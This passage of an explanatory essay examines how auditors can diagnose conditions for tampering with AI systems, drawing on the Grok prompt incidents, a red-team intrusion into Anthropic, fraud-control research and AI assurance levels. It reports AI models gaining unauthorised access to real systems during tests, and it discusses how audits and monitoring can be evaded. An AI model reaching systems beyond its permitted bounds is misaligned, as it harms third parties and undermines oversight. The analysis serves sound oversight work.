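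xAI announced three remedies. It promised additional checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review, which addresses the power to act without approval. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code, so that the public could see and comment on every change. It also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems had missed.

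The statement did not name the person responsible or explain how they had bypassed the review. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the new checks would prevent someone from bypassing it the same way. If the person had been able to switch the review off, as the lender's engineer could, a second reviewer would not have helped.

When Grok later expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, xAI blamed the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. That may be correct, but xAI gave too little detail about the change for outsiders to check this without the change records.

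People noticed the May change quickly because Grok's answers were so strange. Monitoring answers would be much less likely to reveal an instruction to recommend one company's products slightly more often, or to mislead users only on one rare topic. Checking the published prompt is a more promising way to find such changes, provided it matches the prompt Grok is using.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that on 7 July 2025, an update to separate code that Grok depended on restored a set of old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic messages during this period. xAI described the return of the instructions as unexpected, so by its account this was an error and not deliberate interference. But the incident showed that anyone able to change that code could alter Grok's instructions without editing the usual prompt.

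In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison compared xAI's explanation with the prompts it had published. One of the instructions xAI blamed encouraged Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", but Willison reported that this text did not appear anywhere in the published history. He called publishing prompts manually inadequate and recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use. In the terms of Sampath and colleagues, the public record was the same as if the old instructions had never returned.

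xAI did publish a further change that month. Willison (2025) linked to new prompt text telling Grok to rely on its own independent analysis, which xAI added after finding that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The publication proves that xAI disclosed that change, but it can't show that xAI disclosed every change. An outside auditor could settle the matter by comparing the published text with the instructions that the running system loads, at times that xAI's staff could not predict.

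### Why the auditor has to test the map

An auditor who mapped Grok in June 2025 could easily have listed the prompt and the people who edited it but missed the code that brought back the old instructions. Even careful paperwork leaves out routes that nobody thought of, so someone has to try to get in or make a change and see what happens.

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral did this to Anthropic. Anthropic pays outside researchers who find weaknesses in its systems, and Cathedral used AI agents to look for some. Cathedral reported that its agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents got in through weaknesses in business software made by other companies, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which draws on the Washington Post's review of a draft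 of Cathedral's report.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said that the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and the 12-hour figure doesn't include those days.

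The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. In its draft, Cathedral said it showed that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations, and called it a wake-up call for every company in America. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the rules of the testing programme and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Cathedral's reply that it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

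Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from alarm about security. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was also the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the intrusion seem minor.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem, 凤凰网 reports. He said connecting outside applications to company systems is a problem for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

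By Anthropic's account, the researchers made no progress against the software that Anthropic had built, and then succeeded through other companies' products. A map that covered only Anthropic's staff and AI systems would have missed this route. In the take-grant model, a sales application that can read a company's messages holds rights of its own, and whoever takes control of the application acquires those rights.

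Cathedral only read information, so the intrusion does not show whether anyone could have altered Claude. An attacker with more time, or with less regard for the rules of a testing programme, might have found a route that Cathedral did not.

According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. But Anthropic claimed to have detected only part of the activity, and the two companies still disagreed about whether Cathedral had disclosed all of it. An outsider could settle that dispute with a complete log that neither company could edit.

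An assumption can fail without anyone breaking in. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the problem by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar one with its own models. Anyone who had mapped the environment from Anthropic's and its partner's descriptions might have recorded that the models could not reach the internet. Someone could have checked this before the tests began by trying to open a web page from inside the environment.

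An auditor can also test approvals and records by trying, with the company's permission, to make a harmless change without approval, such as adding a blank line to the system prompt. If the software doesn't block the change, the auditor can check whether the log records it and how long the staff take to respond. The auditor should agree on the plan with somebody senior and keep it from the people who watch the log, who might otherwise pay closer attention than usual.

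A few successful tests do not show that the staff would notice every change. If the auditor makes 20 such changes and the staff notice them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the staff would miss fewer than about 14% of similar changes. This figure does not apply to changes made by someone who knows the log well and is trying to avoid it.

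## What a finding about conditions can and cannot establish

If the auditor's tests confirm that the lender's manager can lower the approval score alone and delete the log entry, the lender will want to know how worried to be. That depends partly on whether organisations with weak controls have more fraud than similar organisations with strong ones. Researchers can check this for American companies using auditors' yearly reports on controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because auditors usually filed them before anyone knew which companies would later be accused of fraud.

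### Do weak controls predict fraud?

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, compared auditors' opinions on companies' controls with the frauds that later came to light. Their 2015 draft explains the method in detail. They collected 14,093 opinions for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007, and in 1,488 of them the auditor reported at least one material weakness.

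They then looked for frauds revealed between 2005 and 2010, and linked each one to any opinion from the three years before the fraud was revealed. They counted government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits over false accounts, provided the accusers alleged intent. Of the 127 cases they found, 115 named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both.

The order of events matters because auditors who learn of a fraud usually report a weakness too. Donelson and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of corrections to fraudulent accounts came before a report of a material weakness. They therefore excluded any fraud that came to light less than a week after the company filed the opinion. The shortest remaining gap was 40 days and the average was 526, so probably few of the auditors already knew about the fraud.

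Companies with weak controls also tend to be smaller and to lose money more often, which could affect the amount of fraud. The researchers therefore paired 1,406 of the opinions that reported a weakness with opinions on companies that had never reported one but seemed equally likely to, based on factors including size, losses, growth and bankruptcy risk. Fraud later came to light after 35 of the opinions that reported a weakness (2.49%) and 13 of the others (0.92%).

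The first rate is about 2.7 times the second. With so few frauds, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5. The researchers' statistical analysis of all 14,093 opinions showed a smaller difference. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) reports that, in the published version, revelations of fraud were about 80% or 90% more common at companies with weaknesses than at companies in general.

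### Three ways a weakness might lead to fraud

Donelson and colleagues considered three explanations for the link and worked out what each would predict.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| A weak control over one account lets managers falsify that account | The fraud is in the same area as the weakness | Only 5 of 27 frauds matched |
| An organisation-wide weakness lets managers falsify any account | Organisation-wide weaknesses predict frauds already under way | They did |
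| Weak controls reveal careless or dishonest managers | Weaknesses also predict frauds that start later, and deception outside the accounts | No significant link to either |

An organisation-wide weakness might be an ineffective internal audit department or poor control over entries in the company's books. By far the most common was a shortage of accounting staff or skills, which auditors reported in 748 of the 917 opinions with an organisation-wide weakness. Having an organisation-wide weakness made the odds of an ongoing fraud that later came to light about 2.4 times as high. Weaknesses confined to particular accounts or processes had no significant effect on their own.

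The 27 frauds in the table were already under way when the auditor reported a weakness. The researchers read the legal complaint and the auditor's opinion for each one, and found that only five had a reported weakness in the area of the fraud. When they left those five out, organisation-wide weaknesses still predicted fraud. They also checked revenue separately because most accounting frauds involve it. Weak controls over revenue did not predict fraud, but other weaknesses did.

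A finance director who wants to overstate sales does not need a gap in the sales system if nobody in the accounts department has the skill or standing to question the figures. An auditor who mapped only the weak controls over sales would miss this. People lower down usually have fewer ways to commit fraud. The lender's manager, for example, could push through the bad loans only by using particular rights over the score. Since nearly all of the 127 cases named a top executive, they are a poor guide to how often someone like that manager exploits a specific gap.

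The tests favour the second explanation but do not establish it. The data on weaknesses in particular accounts are compatible with anything from less than half the usual odds of fraud to about double. The second and third explanations also overlap, because the organisation-wide weaknesses include doubts about senior managers' reliability and ethical problems among staff.

When the researchers tested each type of organisation-wide weakness separately, only two predicted fraud: ethical or compliance problems, and weak control over dealings with subsidiaries, foreign operations and related parties. They warned against drawing conclusions from this, since some types were rare and several often occurred together. Still, a company whose auditor complains about ethics may well have dishonest managers as well as weak controls.

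### Did the reports of weaknesses just lead people to look harder?

Andersen's former clients had more frauds exposed because people examined the companies more closely. A reported weakness could have the same effect, by attracting lawyers and regulators or by making auditors work harder the following year. The link between reported weaknesses and exposed fraud would then show only that fraud at these companies was easier to catch.

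Donelson and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they read the complaints in the 36 cases that followed a reported weakness. Only three complaints mentioned the weakness, and dropping those cases did not change the main results. Lawyers want to make the strongest case they can, so they would probably have mentioned a weakness that had helped them. But the researchers acknowledged that a weakness could have prompted an investigation without appearing in the complaint.

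Second, the link remained when they allowed for unusually high audit fees in the following year, which may indicate that the auditor did extra work. Third, they used a score that other researchers had designed to estimate the risk of false accounts from figures such as sales growth. Companies with weaknesses averaged 1.41 on this score, compared with 0.60 for matched companies, which suggests that the accounts themselves were more suspect, whether or not anyone investigated.

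The score is an imperfect proxy for undetected fraud. It can rise because of honest errors, which weak controls also make more likely. It also did not significantly predict revealed fraud in the researchers' analysis once they included other factors. Together, the three tests make it unlikely that extra scrutiny explains the whole link, though it could explain part of it.

### What a weakness means for one company

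Fraud cases are rare enough that even a much higher rate leaves most companies with weak controls without one. Applied to two groups of 1,000 companies, the matched comparison looks like this:

| | Fraud revealed within three years | No fraud revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 companies with a reported weakness | 25 | 975 |
| 1,000 similar companies without one | 9 | 991 |

An investigator would have to examine about 40 companies with weaknesses to find one of these frauds, compared with about 108 similar companies without them. Investigators therefore have good reason to look first at companies with weaknesses, but very little basis for accusing the managers of any one of them.

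Some of the 975 companies may have hidden a fraud that nobody discovered. If only one fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated, about 75 of the 1,000 companies with weaknesses were committing fraud and about 925 were not.

Of the 1,488 reports of weakness, 36, or about 2.4%, preceded revealed fraud. The American Accounting Association mistakenly put the figure at 127 of roughly 1,500, or about 8.5%, and Scofield (2017), in *Sarbanes-Oxley Internal Controls Provisions Forecast Accounting Fraud*, quotes a New York Times article that makes the same mistake. The 127 includes every fraud in the sample, even those at companies with no reported weakness. Using it makes a weakness look more than three times as predictive as it was.

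Most of the frauds also came without this kind of warning. According to the American Accounting Association, 36 of the 127, just under 30%, followed a reported weakness. The share may be lower, because the researchers counted opinions rather than companies in their draft, so a company with weaknesses in two successive years could appear twice. An auditor who investigated only companies with reported weaknesses would have missed at least 70% of the frauds.

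A company with no reported weakness may still have one. Managers can fix a weakness before the end of the year and avoid reporting it, and those who are committing fraud have particular reason to. Donelson and colleagues cite an earlier study of companies that corrected their accounts, most of which had not reported existing weaknesses until after they announced the correction. *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk* (2017) reports that in 2015 Jeanette Franzel, a board member of the PCAOB, asked academics to study whether auditors were finding and disclosing all material weaknesses.

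Even a clean opinion after an earlier warning may provide little assurance. In 18 of the 35 matched cases where fraud followed a reported weakness, the company received a clean opinion before the fraud came out. These frauds took longer to emerge than the others. The researchers were unsure why, but suggested that some managers might have done just enough to satisfy the auditor.

### Why fraud cases alone cannot show prediction

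In its 2026 survey, the ACFE asked fraud examiners for the main control weakness that contributed to each fraud. They named a lack of controls in 33% of cases, override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. When an owner or executive committed the fraud, they named a poor example from the top in 20% of cases.

These figures do not show that organisations without controls are more likely to suffer fraud, because the survey covered only organisations where fraud had occurred. If a third of organisations without fraud also lacked controls, lacking them would not predict fraud, but if only 5% did, it would be a strong warning sign. Donelson and colleagues could measure how well control weaknesses predict fraud because they also included companies where no fraud was discovered.

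Hindsight is another problem. An examiner who knows how a cashier stole money can easily identify the control that would have stopped the theft, but might not have noticed a year earlier that it was missing. Some control must have failed in almost every fraud, so investigators will nearly always find a weakness to blame.

The ACFE also reports that the median loss was 50% lower at organisations that carried out surprise audits and 53% lower at those that actively monitored their data. Surprise audits may help limit losses, or the organisations that use them may differ in other ways. The figures do compare organisations with and without a control, but they cannot show how many frauds the audits prevented, because every organisation compared had suffered a fraud.

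The survey is more useful for deciding what to examine. If override contributed to nearly a fifth of known frauds, an auditor should check whether controls can be overridden as well as whether they exist.

### How checklists can mislead auditors

Auditors have long used checklists of risk factors, often called red flags, to avoid overlooking important factors when they judge the risk of fraud. In 1989 the accounting researcher Pincus tested a questionnaire that directed auditors' attention to possible indicators of fraud. According to Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the questionnaire made no significant difference in a case without fraud, but in a case with fraud, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who did not.

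Pincus suggested that the auditors with the questionnaire might have considered fewer relevant facts, or might have weighed good and bad signs more evenly while the others concentrated on the bad ones. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) had 69 auditors assess a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors with a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower than those without one.

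Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard list of audit procedures. These auditors planned less effective tests for the fraud than auditors who designed their own procedures, and were no more willing to consult a fraud expert. Auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher were more willing to consult an expert, but did not plan better tests.

Wood tested one explanation on 140 senior auditors from four large firms, who had a little over three years' experience on average. They read about a fictional publisher of college textbooks and rated how likely it was to be committing fraud. Some received only relevant facts, while others also received irrelevant ones. An irrelevant fact, such as which days a company gives its staff as paid holidays, should not affect the rating. But irrelevant facts lowered the ratings more for auditors who had a checklist than for those who did not, even when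 the risk of fraud was high.

Wood's explanation is that a checklist gives auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent company, and anything about a client that does not match this picture makes the client look more honest. The holiday schedule then counts in the publisher's favour simply because it is not on the list.

Long checklists also led auditors to focus too much on executives' attitudes and character and neglect other factors, in the view of Zimbelman, a researcher who studied fraud assessments, as reported in BYU News' *Accounting policy proposals won't help catch future Enrons*.

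*The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* suggests an approach that might work better. In that study, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks, and more of the procedures that would target them, when prompted to connect red flags to what the managers were trying to achieve. At the lender, an auditor would note that the manager's bonus depends on approvals, and work out how the manager might earn it by using the power to change the score.

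Experience may also help. Wood cites a study in which irrelevant information influenced senior auditors but not partners or experienced managers. Comparing a company with others could help too. Shipman describes research by Brazel, Jones and Lian, who argue for using industry data and found that the benchmarks auditors use most are worse at flagging fraud than some less popular ones.

Higher risk ratings are not necessarily more accurate. In *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments*, Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson found that 89 auditors gave higher ratings when their guide added capability to the fraud triangle. Higher ratings could help if auditors usually underestimate fraud. But a guide that raised every rating equally would not help them tell honest companies from dishonest ones.

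A reassuring diagnosis can also do harm. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment in which auditors given a low assessment of fraud risk were less sceptical than those given no assessment. An auditor who reads that the lender's controls are strong may ask fewer questions about an odd loan file.

These experiments are a reason for auditors to diagnose fraud risk carefully, but they do not show that diagnosis is useless. They mostly tested general judgements about a company. Whether the lender's manager can edit the log is a narrower question, and the auditor can answer it by trying. The lender's holiday schedule would not change the answer, though the auditor would still have to judge how much the answer matters.

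### Managers who can override sound controls

Some accountants doubted that studying controls would reveal much about fraud by top managers. Donelson and colleagues recount that Kinney argued in 2005 that better controls were unlikely to significantly reduce fraud by managers who override them or collude. Thomas Golden, a forensic accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers, thought companies that had spent millions on controls were wrong to believe the spending had made fraud less likely. According to the American Accounting Association, some argued that dishonest leaders would favour strong controls, because the controls would stop their subordinates from stealing first.

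The results from 2004 to 2007 count against the strongest version of this argument. Nearly all of the frauds involved top executives, who were the people most likely to be able to override a control, yet organisation-wide weaknesses still predicted fraud. A capable accounting team cannot stop a determined chief executive from giving a dishonest order, but it can make the order harder to carry out and increase the chance that somebody objects.

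But Kinney's argument could explain many of the frauds that occurred without a reported weakness. The auditors may have been right that the controls were well designed, and the executives may have overridden them. Managers can override controls at nearly every company, so noting that they can does little to distinguish the dangerous companies from the others.

A map of how each manager could override a particular control is more useful, because it shows whether a finance director would need only a junior technician's help or the agreement of someone who reports to the board.

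### When diagnosis becomes paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, raised a different worry in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He argued that auditors increasingly check organisations' internal controls, and less often the work those controls are supposed to govern. Such audits can become rituals in which the organisation produces documents that are easy to audit, the auditor confirms that they exist, and everyone feels reassured even if the underlying work has not improved.

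Some evidence suggests that diagnosis can become routine. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* describes an experiment in which audit staff assessed risk less accurately when their forms were already filled in with the previous year's information. An auditor who receives last year's list of people with access to the approval score may confirm it without checking and miss a contractor who gained access in June.

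A diagnosis also achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors* examined audits of 202 clients of three large firms over two years, after a new American standard required auditors to assess fraud risk. Auditors changed their procedures or staffing in response to these assessments in about 20% of the first year's audits and 31% of the second year's. The remaining audits may not have needed changes, or the auditors may have filled in the forms without acting on them.

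Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits that rely on policies and interviews, and less to those in which the auditor tests the controls by trying to get round them.

Testing does not remove the danger completely. If the auditor makes the same harmless change every year, the lender's staff may learn to block that change and neglect others. The auditor would have to keep varying the tests, which takes more time and skill than completing a checklist.

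### Suspicion of innocent people

A condition for fraud does not prove anybody's guilt, though people may treat it as proof. Donelson and colleagues call a reported weakness a "red flag" that indicates a higher probability that managers are committing fraud. This is accurate for companies as a group, but a reader who applies it to one company might conclude that its managers are probably committing fraud, although no fraud came to light at 975 of every 1,000 companies with a reported weakness.

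The risk of injustice is greater when the supposed warning concerns someone's behaviour or private life. The ACFE reports that 84% of the fraudsters in its survey had shown at least one behavioural red flag, but the survey did not measure how many honest employees show one. Suppose that 40% of them do, and that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees are committing fraud. About 8 fraudsters and 396 honest employees would then show a red flag, so someone who showed one would have about a 2% chance of being a fraudster.

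The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Red flags of fraud* similarly warns that warning signals are not always followed by fraud. It adds that the most productive investment in fraud control is likely to be reducing opportunities and improving oversight, which an organisation can often do without judging anyone's character. The lender can stop managers from editing the log whether or not it trusts the current manager. A reliable log would also protect an honest manager, because it could show that somebody else had changed the score.

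An auditor can reduce the harm by reporting which role has too much power, without suggesting that the person in that role has misused it. This is harder in a small company where only one person has the role, and colleagues may suspect misuse when that person loses access.

Pressure and rationalization are harder to report fairly. The lender can change a bonus scheme that rewards reckless lending, but it usually cannot remove an employee's debts. If the auditor reports that a particular loan officer has money troubles, the officer loses some privacy and perhaps a promotion, and the lender still has to find out whether anyone has tampered with the loans.

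## How far audits of AI systems examine conditions

Zweers and colleagues criticize audits of AI systems for concentrating on outcomes. An auditor with that focus at the lender would check whether its model treats applicants fairly and predicts defaults well, but not who can edit the log. The criticism is largely right about outside assessments of the most advanced models, but less fair to auditors of government systems. By 2022, a Dutch public auditor was already asking who could access and change nine algorithms.

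### What each kind of audit looks for

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which test how a system responds to different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which assess the provider's governance and quality management. Research on both kinds was flourishing, but the two groups of researchers seldom engaged with each other's work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) divides audits into six categories. Four broad kinds cover most of what a fraud auditor would want to know.

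| Kind of audit | Example at the lender | What it looks for | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and performance tests | Compare approvals and defaults across groups of applicants | Bad outcomes, which are at most weak signs of wrongdoing | Black-box access or records of past decisions |
| Model evaluations | Try to make the chatbot reveal customers' data | Signs and conditions, but only within the model and its filters | Black-box access at least, and often white-box access to find hidden behaviour |
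| Operational audits | Examine the data supply, settings and logs | Signs and conditions | Outside-the-box access to records and running systems |
| Governance audits | Read the policies and interview the people who approve changes | Mostly conditions | Documents and interviews |

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows the limits of bias tests. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The tool's developer replied that the scores were fair by a different measure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the case to show that auditors can draw opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has settled what counts as fair. Neither analysis could show who was able to alter COMPAS.

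Model evaluations find one kind of condition that makes wrongdoing possible, a model's dangerous capabilities. A model that can write working attack code makes crime easier for its users, whether or not any of them has tried to use it that way. But testing for this ability does not show which of the developer's staff could secretly change the model. The searches for hidden objectives described earlier look for signs that someone has already done so.

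Operational and governance audits look well beyond outcomes and come closer to examining the conditions for fraud, but they can still miss them. An operational auditor might confirm that the lender's log has run without a break all year but never check whether the manager can delete an entry. A governance auditor might read a policy that requires two approvals but never check whether the software enforces it.

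The complaint by Zweers and colleagues is well supported for the most capable models, often called frontier models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that assessors concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. Assessors paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk, their safety culture, or the controls around the model.

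Access partly explains this. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own staff typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and independent researchers have only black-box access. The people with the least reason to protect the company therefore tend to have the most limited access.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands had no basic requirements for government algorithms, so its national auditor, the Netherlands Court of Audit, wrote some and published them in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). In May 2022 the Court reported how well nine algorithms met them. It had chosen algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on citizens or businesses, and seemed especially likely to cause problems, so the results can't be generalized to all government algorithms.

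The full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (the Court's name in Dutch), lists 16 questions about IT management. Most of them concern conditions:

- Does the organisation keep logs, so that someone can later find out when the algorithm changed?
- Does it adjust access rights as soon as an employee leaves or changes jobs?
- Does it stop users from holding conflicting rights?
- Do administrators share general accounts, and are there more of these accounts than the number of administrators justifies?
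- Do different people request, authorise and carry out changes to access rights?
- Does someone test and approve changes to the code?

The Court also said that organisations should record all work on an algorithm, because the records make it possible to discover who made a mistake and whether anyone misused their access.

The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. If a control was ineffective, they treated the remaining risk as high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of the most important points.

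Three of the nine algorithms passed, and all three were technically simple. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, and one checks benefit payments. The three that handled housing benefits, state pensions and Covid support for businesses failed mainly because of weak IT controls. The last three, which belonged to the police, the migration directorate and the office for identity data, failed on several counts.

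The best-known finding, as stated in the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), is that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The Dutch report differs slightly, stating that these organisations could not tell whether *only* the staff who needed access had it, or whether only those staff could change the algorithm. An organisation could have a complete list of accounts and still fail on this point if nobody had checked which accounts were necessary.

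Contracts caused some of the opacity. The identity data office had outsourced an algorithm that checks passport photographs, but the terms about how it worked were unclear, and the office could not verify that it still did its job. The Court had much less trouble understanding most of the algorithms, because it could inspect the models and the agencies could explain in outline how they worked. This suggests that a better contract can sometimes remove opacity, although most of these algorithms were far simpler than a large language model.

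The audit was almost entirely diagnosis. The Court did not report that anyone had tampered with an algorithm, and its methods would probably not have detected tampering. They also do not include trying to make an unauthorised change, so an organisation with convincing paperwork could have passed with a control that did not work.

The government's response shows that a diagnosis can achieve little at first. The state secretary for digitalisation asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while they were being fixed, and she was satisfied with their answers for the time being. Several agencies disputed the findings. The Court replied that its criteria came from existing standards and laws, and called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

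Later reports suggest that the underlying problems persisted. The Court published a study of 70 government organisations in October 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The organisations were using or had tested 433 AI systems, and DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that about half had not been properly assessed for risks. Only 5% were in the public register of algorithms, and outsiders cannot ask who controls a system if they do not know it exists.

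The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek EZ en NGF* (May 2026) found that the economic affairs ministry still lacked a good central overview of who was authorised to use its systems. The finding concerned the ministry's IT in general, not its algorithms. But the agency that ran the Covid support scheme belongs to that ministry, and access was one of its weak points in 2022.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

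Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine frontier developers as whole companies, including their models, their computing hardware and the way they make decisions. They warn that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk, and they describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot but misses an internal model with wider permissions.
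- The model stays the same, but someone changes its system prompt, filters or other settings after the audit.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the weights are not.

The lender's manager exploits the second of these by lowering the approval score while the model stays the same.

To show how far readers can rely on an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

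| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Any intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
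| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of test results, basic security failures | Sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment, problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high (several years) | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
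| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

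This timetable is a problem for anyone who wants to detect fraud. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, may catch errors but are less likely to catch intentional deception. Auditors at AAL-1 largely take the company's word, and even those at AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

Auditors have better prospects with diagnosis than with detection. An AAL-2 auditor who interviews engineers and reads the records of past releases could discover that one engineer can both change the system prompt and edit the log. A company could still mislead the auditor to hide this weakness, but most companies that have it probably don't know they do.

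At AAL-2, the auditor also looks for one specific sign of wrongdoing, a mismatch between the audited model and the model in public use, by comparing statistical patterns in their outputs. At the lender, this could expose a manager who had swapped in a different model for the audit, but it might not expose one who had changed only the approval score, which is separate from the model.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. A frontier developer could afford these audits, but a small lender would need something closer to the Dutch questionnaire.

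### What outside reviewers have seen

When Brundage and colleagues wrote, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access. A few government institutes had seen more, including models' written reasoning and some internal documents. Developers often updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess the risks, and some did not even name the evaluators they had used.

A few early reviews were of the kind Brundage and colleagues want. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In both cases the reviewers assessed the company's own account of its risks. This goes beyond testing outputs, but it gives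 the company considerable influence over what the reviewers examine.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which relays a Reuters investigation from October 2026, reports that both companies also sought control over what independent evaluators publish when negotiating with them. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some cuts are reasonable, because a reviewer should not publish a weakness that has not been fixed. But if the company decides what to remove, readers cannot tell whether it removed a security detail or something embarrassing.

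In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. How much these auditors learn about who can alter a model will depend largely on the access their contracts give them.

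### What the law requires

Several laws already require AI companies to deal with conditions for interference, but few of them require an independent check.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone independent check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15: high-risk systems must resist unauthorised alteration | Original start date of 2 August 2026, which the European Commission proposed to postpone | Not for most high-risk systems, including credit scoring |
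| EU AI Act, Article 12: high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | As for Article 15 | As for Article 15 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: developers protect powerful models from unauthorised access and theft | Voluntary, but it helps developers meet a legal duty that has applied since August 2025 | No regular audit of all security controls, though the EU's AI Office can investigate |
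| California's SB 53: large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification | In force since January 2026 | No |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: large developers write plans to reduce risk | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year |

The AI Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the lender's model would probably qualify. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and it mentions the poisoning of training data. That wording fits an outside attacker much better than the lender's manager, an employee who changes the score through an ordinary account.

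Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and other articles generally require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. But Article 12 does not expressly require the logs to be protected from editing. The lender's log could satisfy the wording even if the manager can alter it.

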